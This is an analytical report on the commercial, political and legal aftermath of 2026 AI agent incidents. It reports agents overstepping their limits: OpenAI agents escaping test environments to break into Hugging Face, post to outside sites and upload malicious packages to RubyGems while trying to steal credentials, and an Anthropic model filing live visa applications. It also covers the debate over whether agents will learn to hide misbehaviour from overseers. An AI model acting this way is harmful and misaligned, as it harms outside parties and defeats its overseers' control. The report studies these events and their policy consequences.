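One crash helped to close Cruise, but Tesla kept selling its cars after hundreds of crashes. The number of failures mattered less than who could stop the business. Cruise needed a permit to carry passengers without a driver, and the state could withdraw it. Tesla needed no such permit because a human driver remained responsible for watching the road, which also let the company blame many of the crashes on inattention.

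Cruise was easier to close because it had cost GM billions of dollars and earned very little. GM attributed its decision to the time and money that a robotaxi business would still need in a competitive market, so the crash may only have hastened the end of a struggling project. Tesla's driving software, by contrast, was a large part of why investors valued the company so highly. A developer whose best-selling model misbehaves is in Tesla's position unless a regulator can suspend the model.

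### OpenAI's sales in 2026

The timing of OpenAI's sales offers little evidence that customers punished developers for the agent incidents of 2026. OpenAI had the most publicised incidents, so any such effect should have shown up there first.

| Period | News about AI failures | Commercial news |
|---|---|---|
| July to September | Hugging Face break-in, posts on the German wiki, first disclosures | OpenAI's revenue grows about 50% on the previous quarter; it rules out a 2026 listing |
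| October and November | Anthropic discloses that a model filed real visa applications | OpenAI's revenue stalls; Anthropic lists at $1.5 trillion |
| December 4 | | Nvidia falls 8% and CoreWeave 12% after reports of OpenAI's stall |

The 50% figure comes from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Business customers, who have the most to lose from an uncontrolled agent, do not seem to have left either. OpenAI said that its annualised revenue from them doubled in the third quarter, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Annualised revenue is an informal measure that projects recent sales over a whole year, and OpenAI would not explain how it calculates the figure.

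At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. People familiar with the company mainly blamed its new model, GPT-6.2. Some early testers complained about the model's quality, not its safety, and one recommended an Anthropic model for programming instead.

But GPT-6.2 can't fully explain the shortfall. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*, reports that both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI expected in October as well as November. OpenAI didn't introduce GPT-6.2 until November, and Google's popular Neon model arrived even later, so something else was holding back sales in October. Competition from Anthropic's existing models is an obvious candidate.

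Another possibility is a delayed reaction to the incidents. The worst publicity came in September, and a large business needs time to move its work to another supplier. OpenAI's target implies that it expected about $62.5 billion a year, so the shortfall was about $12.5 billion. If safety worries caused a tenth of that shortfall, they would cost OpenAI $1.25 billion a year, about seven times what it was spending on its review of past agent activity. A loss of that size would justify a great deal of safety work, even though nobody could detect it in the published figures.

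The incidents may also have reduced OpenAI's sales indirectly. If its pause in training delayed improvements that customers wanted, the safety problems caused some of the disappointment over GPT-6.2, although customers would have seen the problem as poor quality.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would not reliably show how customers reacted to the break-in at Hugging Face, because Anthropic had incidents of its own and gains some of the customers OpenAI loses. But OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the quarter of the break-in, which probably would not have happened if customers had been seriously alarmed. The reaction was weak from the first major incident, before the public could have grown tired of such incidents.

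### Listing plans, valuations and partners

The clearest commercial consequence of the incidents was the delay of OpenAI's public offering. On September 12, a week after the company admitted that its agents had been writing to outside websites, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an offering in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that he cited the work still needed on safety and alignment. The Jerusalem Post's *Altman says OpenAI's IPO 'won't happen this year'* quotes him as calling the present "an ill-advised moment to go public".

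OpenAI's revenue was still growing quickly that September, so the company had less need than it would have had in December to delay its IPO for financial reasons and blame safety. Politics probably influenced the decision too. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) notes that fears of an AI catastrophe had grown in the days before Altman spoke.

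OpenAI could afford to wait, since Forlini reports that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet and expected to use up $45 billion in 2026, a rate it could sustain for almost three years. But by early December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing both the amount and the valuation it was asking for, which Faisal gives as $1.25 trillion. Flat sales and heavy losses are enough to explain investors' hesitation, and there is no good way to tell how much the incidents added.

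Anthropic went ahead with its listing, although it too had reported misbehaviour by a model. In October it disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them. Anthropic's listing plans became public the same month, and in November it raised $81 billion in the largest share offering ever. Its $1.5 trillion valuation was slightly lower than expected, but by December 4 the shares were trading 45% higher.

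Investors thus knew about Anthropic's incident when they bought. They may have judged it minor, credited the company for reporting it, or cared mainly about its lead in sales to businesses. Their enthusiasm shows that a developer can disclose a failure shortly before a listing and still raise a very large sum.

The share prices of OpenAI's business partners are another place to look for an effect, but a small one would be hard to detect. Suppose a partner worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of OpenAI. An incident that cut OpenAI's value by 4%, or $50 billion, would cost the partner $12.5 billion, about 0.4% of its own value. Share prices often move more than that in a day for no obvious reason.

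Share prices react more visibly at companies that depend more on AI spending. On December 4, after reports that OpenAI's sales had stalled, shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, fell 8%, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12%. Even here the cause is unclear, because Nvidia's chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before.

### The boycott of early 2026

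Users have shown they will leave a chatbot for reasons other than price or quality. In early 2026 campaigners urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions for political reasons. They objected to a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Donald Trump. The campaign grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the American military. Anthropic had just refused the military's terms, and its chatbot, Claude, rose to the top of Apple's American app chart.

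No AI system had malfunctioned, so the boycott is not evidence of how users respond to failures, but it helps explain why the failures that summer had so little visible effect on sales. In February, angry users could easily switch to a company that had publicly taken the opposite side. After the agent incidents, users worried about runaway AI could find reports of misbehaving models at Anthropic as well. The boycott's supporters could also feel that leaving expressed their opinion, whether or not it changed OpenAI's behaviour.

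The boycott did no obvious lasting damage to OpenAI either, since its revenue grew quickly between the second and third quarters. App rankings measure new downloads, and many of these come from people who also keep using their old chatbot, so rankings can change dramatically while revenue hardly changes.

### Whether danger advertises capability

Some critics of the AI companies argue that frightening incidents are good for business, because an agent that can break into a technology company must be very capable, and businesses pay for capability. Investors pay for it too. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that companies whose shares usually rise with good news about AI beat other companies by a wider margin around major model releases.

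Customers learn about an agent's ability as well as its obedience from an incident, so an incident can make the agent more attractive to them. Suppose a business believes that an agent's work on a task is worth $100 when it follows instructions and nothing when it doesn't, and that it follows them 95% of the time. Each task is then worth $95 on average. After an incident, the business decides that the agent is more capable than it had thought, with work worth $110 when it follows instructions, but that it follows them only 90% of the time. Each task is now worth $99 on average.

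The result changes if the business has to pay for the damage a disobedient agent causes. If each disobedient run causes $100 of damage, a task was worth $90 to the business before the incident and is worth $89 afterwards. A dangerous incident is therefore better publicity for an agent when other people bear the damage, as they did at Hugging Face. Making developers or their customers pay for such damage would weaken this effect.

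Some of the evidence fits the argument. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the quarter of the break-in. In the study by Song and colleagues, accuracy failures, which make a product look incompetent, cost companies more than safety failures. But AI sales were already growing quickly. OpenAI also sells cybersecurity products, and a company that buys them after reading about rogue agents may want protection rather than be impressed by what the agents can do.

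Altman's decision in September counts against the strongest version of the argument that danger is good publicity for AI companies. If alarm about his company's models had been good publicity, September would have been a good time to sell shares. A fairer test would compare sales after incidents that reveal unexpected ability with sales after incidents that reveal only unreliability, such as a model inventing earnings figures for a Californian county. If the argument is right, sales should hold up better after the first kind.

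### Whether one failure lowers trust in other AI systems

Experiments suggest that people readily blame one AI system's failure on AI in general. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies of AI in public services, with 3,724 participants. Participants who learned that an algorithm had made a mistake expected a different algorithm to fail too. Participants were less inclined to expect one official to repeat another's mistake. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

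Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) found a similar effect for immoral behaviour in *The AI Double Standard*. In their first experiment, with 720 participants, a chatbot's bad behaviour lowered people's opinion of chatbots in general, but a human assistant's lowered their opinion of human assistants about as much. In the second, with 684 participants, the wrongdoer had a name and was described simply as "an AI" or "a human". People's opinion of other AIs still fell, but their opinion of other humans did not.

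Both papers measure opinions shortly after people read a story, and neither shows that anyone stops using a product. If the opinions affect behaviour, they weaken each developer's reason to be safer than its competitors, as the 2007 toy recalls did for toymakers.

Investors have not drawn such broad conclusions so far. In the study of five financial companies, the rest of the industry lost only 0.13% over three days. In 2026, investors paid record sums for Anthropic's shares four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The boycott suggests users can also tell AI companies apart when the difference is easy to see. Most people could name a company that had turned down the military more easily than one whose agents stay within the systems they are allowed to use.

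## Public opinion and political demand after repeated AI incidents

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down and the government to regulate them, but very few chose a candidate for that reason. A poll that asked the same question before and after the summer's agent incidents found almost no change, which suggests the incidents had neither worn down public concern nor clearly raised it. Members of Congress proposed several strict bills, but none had become law by early December.

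### Concern before and after the summer

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 53% of American adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% thought it would do more good and 13% gave no opinion. The pollsters describe this as little changed from their March 30 poll. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and wrote to the German wiki, and the company began publishing its other cases.

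The comparison would miss a change smaller than about 4 points, which is the margin of error on the difference between the polls (3 × √2) if each has a margin of 3 points. The question also asks about daily life, so someone horrified that agents had attacked a software company could give the same answer in both months because she still expected AI to help her with her own work.

The Pew Research Center has asked people a similar question every year since 2021 about how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest survey ran from June 22 to 28, 2026, less than three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so it doesn't measure opinion after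 the disclosure.

The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but public concern stayed the same. The one big jump in concern came while ChatGPT, released in late November 2022, was spreading to the general public. People may have been reacting more to the technology's arrival than to its failures.

Several other September polls found concern about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted from September 24 to 28 with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In that survey, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans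 worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Respondents supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, by 86% to 9%.

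Each of these is a single reading, so it shows the level of concern but not whether concern is rising or falling. Comparing polls from different months usually doesn't show this either, because their questions are worded differently. In early July, the Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In late September, 39% told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI. Dissatisfaction with the parties did not necessarily fall by 12 points over the summer, because a person can disagree with both parties' policies and still think one of them would handle AI better.

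Opinion about AI did shift on one subject, jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), published by Gallup, found that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. Park reports that concern about job losses and concern among young adults were both still climbing. The public was still responding to news about AI in general, though rogue agents probably had little to do with the rise in job worries.

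### What a flat line can hide

If people had settled their view of AI and the incidents merely confirmed it, their poll answers would stay steady. Habituation can also produce steady answers, because most poll questions record only which side a person is on, not how strongly they feel about it.

A poll that asks only whether people are concerned can miss changes in how concerned they are. Suppose people's concern runs from 0 to 10, and anyone above 5 tells a pollster that she is concerned. A shocking incident moves a million people from 6 to 9, and over the following months they get used to such incidents and drift back to 6. The poll would show stable concern throughout, because these people were always above 5.

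The problem is worst when nearly everyone already gives the same answer. In September, 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. An incident could raise that figure by at most nine points, so the question could hardly detect sensitisation. It could detect habituation only once people cared so little that they called guardrails unimportant.

Answers to the question of whether AI will do more harm than good have more room to change, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 530 people in a group of 1,000 expect more harm in March. If 60 of them grow used to AI and stop expecting more harm by September, while 60 others become alarmed and start to, the total is still 530. Pollsters would see those 120 changes only if they interviewed the same people both times, rather than a new sample each time.

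The strength of people's concern is a better measure of fatigue than the total share who are concerned. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 38% of respondents said they were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35% said they were somewhat concerned. If people get used to AI incidents, many should move from "very" to "somewhat" before they stop being concerned at all. If 25% were very concerned and 48% somewhat concerned when the question was repeated in 2027, that would be evidence of fatigue, even though the total would still be 73%.

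### Few votes turned on AI

A politician may know that 86% of voters want safety standards without knowing how many would vote against her for opposing them. That depends on the issue's salience, which for AI was low on most measures in 2026. In Punchbowl News' spring survey of senior congressional staff, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% listed inflation and the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the November midterm elections, while 6% listed AI or data centres. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found in late October that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

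An NBC News poll that month found that 3% of voters considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters after the election what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1% (Adam Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Newsweek, 2026). But CBS News exit polls found that data centres had been a major factor for more than half of voters (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

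| Question | Who answered | Result for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Which three issues will matter most to voters? | Senior congressional staff, spring | 6% named them |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? | Voters, October | 3% named them |
| What drove your vote? | Voters, after the election | 1% named them |
| How much did data centres matter to your vote? | Voters, exit polls | A major factor or more for over half |

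These results differ mainly because the first three questions forced people to choose, while the last let them rate every issue on the list as major. A voter who is angry about her electricity bill and blames a new data centre for it might name the cost of living as her most important issue and still call data centres a major factor. Reason similarly notes that electricity prices were voters' main worry about data centres.

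None of these questions measures how many votes AI changed. According to CBS News, most Republican voters also opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

AI is still a low priority for voters, but its importance to them is rising. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* describes a ranking of 39 issues by their importance to voters. AI ranked 29th, but it had climbed further in a year than any other issue and had passed guns, climate change and abortion. Because almost nobody voted on AI in 2024, it could become several times more important to voters and still decide few elections.

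If 1% of voters choose based only on AI and four-fifths of them prefer the stricter candidate, that candidate gains 0.6 percentage points over the opponent. That would decide some close elections, but a candidate would gain more from a slightly better message on prices. The industry also had money to spend against stricter candidates. Mills notes that Leading the Future, a political network supported by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in 2025.

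### Data centres on the ballot

Voters acted on AI most decisively when a local ballot asked them about data centres and nothing else. On November 3 there were 41 such contests, and opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped to get them built. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement. (Reason, writing the day after the election, counted two defeats for opponents.)

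A ballot measure removes the problem of salience, because someone who ranks data centres twentieth among political issues can vote against one without giving up anything on the nineteen they care about more. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. So the November results were close to what opinion alone would predict. If states put AI safety rules to a direct vote, the 86% who support independent standards might matter far more than they do in a congressional race.

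It is harder to tell how data centres affected candidates' results. The Democrats who took control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia all had a hard line on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats when it was published were "AI boosters" on its scorecard of votes and statements. Whether that share is unusually high depends on how many House Republicans were boosters before the election. If 80% were, a group of 15 chosen at random would contain about 12.

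As evidence on the other side, Reason mentions that Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. It suggests that Democrats had little to gain from the subject because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres. Candidates in difficult seats may also have been more willing to try a new issue.

People in this backlash complained mostly about electricity bills, water and the environment rather than AI failures. In Cygnal's focus groups, some called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's webinar that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control.

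Opposition to data centres gives developers little incentive to build safer systems, because a ban hurts a careful developer as much as a careless one. Developers can answer complaints about electricity by paying for new power stations, which does nothing to keep an agent inside its test environment. The backlash may help indirectly by making politicians less afraid of the industry. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. But a party could satisfy that demand with rules about land and water rather than safety.

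### How public attention rises and fades

The best-known account of how interest in a public problem fades is the issue-attention cycle, which the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first only specialists worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. Gradually people realise how much a solution would cost, often because many of them benefit from the arrangement that causes the problem. Some become discouraged, some avoid the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. Once a newer issue takes over, the old problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes created at the height of the alarm usually carry on.

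Downs's discouraged citizens resemble the resigned customers in privacy surveys, and his bored ones resemble people who have habituated. But in his account, enthusiasm falls when people realize what they would have to give up to solve the problem, which could happen after a single incident. Habituation requires many incidents and can happen even if nobody considers those sacrifices. If support for AI regulation fell during a debate about higher prices or slower medical research, Downs's account would explain the decline better. If it fell during a long run of disclosures in which nobody discussed such tradeoffs, habituation would be more likely.

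In September 2026 Americans had hardly begun to experience what they would have to give up for AI safety. People who supported standards "even if it slows down AI development" were accepting an unspecified delay to something most people already thought was moving too fast. The reasons against slowing down were not yet very popular. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting technological innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China.

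The issue-attention cycle is easier to recognise afterwards than to predict, because Downs did not specify how long each stage lasts. Almost any rise and fall in attention fits it, even if attention later rises again.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland used the term "focusing event" for the kind of event that sets off this alarm. A focusing event is sudden, relatively rare, and harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. Groups that prefer the status quo lose some of their advantage because they can no longer keep the problem off the agenda. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska is a standard example. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for well over a decade, and it passed a law the year after the spill.

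The Hugging Face break-in only partly fits Birkland's definition. It was sudden and suggested that worse could follow, but the victims were a software company and a few website owners rather than a town or a coastline. OpenAI also knew about some of the agents' activity weeks or months before anyone else, which gave it time to prepare its account. And if agents keep breaking out, the events will no longer be rare. The definition therefore implies that the tenth similar breakout would do less to change the agenda than the first. A breakout that did something new, such as shutting down a hospital, would count as rare again.

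Public concern also depends on whether people can see what went wrong. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 American participants scenarios based on publicly reported incidents. The 24 scenarios illustrated 12 ways in which chatbots and similar systems fail. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures in how a developer had designed or released the system, including problems with the data it had collected. An agent that escapes from a badly secured test environment belongs to this second group. Ordinary users would never notice the escape, so public concern depends on researchers and journalists to find and explain it.

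Events in September 2026 showed how much public and political reaction depends on how AI risk is explained. About seven weeks after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that people in the industry sincerely believed AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) says this set off new demands in Washington. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), which criticizes the coverage, describes a press in "a foamy, hysterical froth" for much of a week.

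Journalists had evidently not tired of the subject after two months of disclosures, though Bode gives an impression rather than a count of articles. The story revived partly because someone was willing to quit over it. Testing whether attention to the incidents themselves was fading would require counting articles and internet searches for each disclosure, and comparing disclosures of similar severity. OpenAI's six cases on September 16 would not suit this comparison, because they were milder than the break-in and came out together.

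### Gun bills after mass shootings

Mass shootings in the United States are a test of whether repeated shocks still move legislators. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, 2020) uses a quarter of a century of state gun bills and laws to compare a state's legislation in the year after a mass shooting there with legislation in other states and years. A single shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced by 15%, and the effect grew with media coverage.

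In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in the year after a shooting. There was no significant effect on the laws passed by Democratic-controlled legislatures, and no significant increase anywhere in laws tightening restrictions. A shooting gives gun control supporters a reason to act, but it also gives their opponents a reason to argue that more people should be able to carry a gun in self-defence, and the party with the majority decides whose proposals become law.

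The study does not compare a state's first shooting with its fifth, so some decline is possible. But its data come from a period with dozens of well-known shootings, and the average effect was still substantial, so legislators had clearly not stopped responding.

Gun policy also suggests that the 86% who want safety standards for AI may not get them. For years, polls have found that between eight and nine in ten Americans support background checks on all gun buyers, but Congress has not required them. Many of the minority who oppose such laws vote on the issue, and organisations on their side make sure legislators know it.

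The parties are less divided over AI than over guns. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted Republicans more. Similar shares of both parties' supporters wanted the government to make human control a priority. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, pointed out that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the places that voted to restrict data centres. An AI incident could therefore still lead to bipartisan laws. It could also lead to laws that helped developers. After a break-in, a legislator might argue that American companies need to build stronger AI faster to defend against such attacks, and the fear of falling behind China would make that argument more persuasive.

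### What Congress did

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI systems. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

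The bills differ in how far they bind developers. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies, making developers liable for some of what their models do to outsiders, and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It was still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

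As with gun bills after a shooting, the proposals show that legislators noticed the incidents, but the incidents were not the only cause. Trahan's bill revised an earlier one, and by autumn Congress was also responding to Coxon's resignation, fears about jobs and AI executives' calls for a slowdown. A bill also imposes no requirements on developers until it becomes law. President Trump had pushed back against slowing AI development because he thought China would gain from it, and if he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. According to Fortune, 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI, but almost nobody had voted on the issue in the election just held.

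There was also little organised public demand for these laws. When New York's city council held a hearing on AI safety, Fortune's photograph showed a small group of supporters with signs outside City Hall. One Minnesota truck driver who answered the AP-NORC poll worried about losing his job to self-driving lorries and mentioned the film *Terminator*. He said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He was still concerned, and sounded more resigned than bored.

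Timing may matter more than the size of the majority. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If it passed in the spring of 2027, they would begin in the autumn of 2028, when the public might have largely forgotten the incidents of 2026. Under Downs's cycle this is not necessarily a problem, since public alarm has to last only until the vote. But the industry could also use those 18 months to ask for exemptions while fewer people were paying attention.

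### Whether incidents work as warning shots

People who worry about AI catastrophes often talk about a warning shot, meaning a failure that could frighten governments into acting but would be small enough to recover from. They disagree about whether governments would act, and each side can cite events from 2026 as evidence.

Futrelle is optimistic in the sense that he thinks the warning should bring "aggressive" regulation. He compares the summer's disclosures to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there are more. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta followed the Hugging Face incident, and then came the German wiki incident and an attack on RubyGems, a store of code that programmers across the software industry rely on. On this view, repetition strengthens the case for regulation, as the second 737 MAX crash strengthened the case for grounding the aircraft. Congress produced tougher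 proposals within months, and AI executives asked for a slowdown.

One objection is that none of the bills had passed and executives risk little by asking for rules they expect Congress not to write. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, summed up the industry's message to politicians as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really." Companies can also dispute what happened. Researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI insisted the agents' actions were "benign".

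Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, argued in 2022 that warning shots probably wouldn't change much. He pointed to COVID-19, which killed millions of people and was a very clear warning of biological danger. Governments still did not ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though specialists had been asking for limits for years. Since the pandemic did not bring about that fairly simple measure, Soares saw little reason to expect a smaller AI disaster to produce the much harder measures he thinks are necessary.

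COVID-19 may be an imperfect comparison, because scientists never agreed on whether research had caused the pandemic, whereas OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages describing what they were doing. Governments also did a great deal about COVID-19 itself, including paying for vaccines at record speed. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, the Trump administration ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The example therefore now suggests slow and partial action more than inaction. Because AI changes so quickly, slow action may be nearly as bad as none.

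Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), computer scientists who have long criticised predictions of AI catastrophe, argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the incidents were primarily a security failure. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. They recommend making companies liable for what their agents do and setting standards for how companies organise their safety work. They consider controlling more capable agents an unsolved problem, but think enough investment could keep up with it.

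Their best evidence is that the agents' misbehaviour became public early, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Society's reaction was "fierce" even though the harm was relatively small, and they credit AI safety advocates with keeping up the pressure. If dangerous behaviour always shows up first in clumsy and fairly harmless forms, society will get many warnings and can respond to each.

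Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the break-in, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same messages. She thinks the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, that future groups of agents could hide better, and that companies could play down what they find. So she doubts the world will get another warning this clear before it is too late.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether agents will learn to hide their misbehavior before companies learn to control them. If agents do learn to hide it, a drop in public concern could be mistaken for a sign of better safety or of fatigue. Suppose agents seriously misbehave 100 times in one year and outsiders find out about 50 of the cases. The next year they misbehave 300 times but hide it so well that outsiders find out about only 30. News coverage would shrink and public concern might ease, even though misbehavior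 had tripled. Kapoor and Narayanan's case for optimism depends on failures staying visible, so it is strongest when outsiders can inspect a company's records.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. The concession is important because if a company with OpenAI's resources skipped precautions that experts already knew about, companies can leave even a manageable problem unaddressed unless outsiders press them to act. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether the fierce reaction will lead to real changes in how companies behave.

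Bode sees no evidence that software is about to exterminate anyone, and thinks talk of doomsday distracts from the fact that American regulators barely function any more. His point about enforcement is fair, since a new safety law would achieve little if the agency enforcing it had no staff or independence. But the polls show little sign that doomsday stories had crowded out all other concerns. In September, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. The three bills that followed the alarm would also each create a regulator.

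Laws based on the security reading may even be easier to pass. Requiring developers to isolate their tests and monitor their agents costs far less than halting development, so fewer people would withdraw their support over the cost. Kapoor and Narayanan say they agree with safety researchers on many such measures. The two camps could back the same rule without agreeing on whether the break-in was a near catastrophe or a case of negligence. But such a rule would mostly guard against failures like those of 2026, while Cotra worries about agents that have learned not to repeat them.

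## Costs that last after attention fades: liability, insurance and mandatory reporting

Lawsuits, insurance premiums and reporting duties can keep pressure on an AI developer long after the public has lost interest in an incident. By December 2026, litigation had advanced the furthest of the three, with OpenAI facing suits from ten states and dozens of injury claims. Insurers were mostly trying to exclude AI from their policies, and many of the year's incidents would not have met the reporting laws' thresholds.

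### What Equifax paid after its shares had recovered

Equifax, an American credit bureau, announced in September 2017 that hackers had taken the personal data of about 147 million people. They had used a software flaw for which a patch had been available since March. The company's shares fell by about a third in just over a week but were close to their old price by July 2019. That month, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, to settle with federal agencies, most states and the victims. It also had to let outsiders assess its security every two years for two decades and spend at least $1 billion on data security over five years.

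To win damages, a claimant generally has to show that the company failed to meet a legal duty and that the failure caused a loss. Publicity matters mainly because it helps people discover they have a claim.

The settlement cost Equifax money, but its effect on the company's security is harder to judge. Equifax had already announced a technology programme of about $1.25 billion, so it might have spent much of the $1 billion the settlement required anyway. Even $700 million is less than $5 per victim. Delay also weakens the incentive, because $700 million due five years after an incident is worth about $435 million on the day of the incident, at a discount rate of 10%.

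### Ten states and a federal agency

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the safeguards and reports it had produced since July.

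Part of the case rests on public nuisance, a very old legal claim against conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. Ordinary damages compensate for past losses, so a developer pays little for an escape that could have been catastrophic but did little harm. A nuisance claim can address the danger itself, if the court accepts that testing AI models carelessly is a nuisance.

The possible fine depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court found 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending each day on its review of past agent activity. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, the total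 would be $5 billion. In an earlier California case, courts counted individual marketing communications about pelvic implants as violations, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million.

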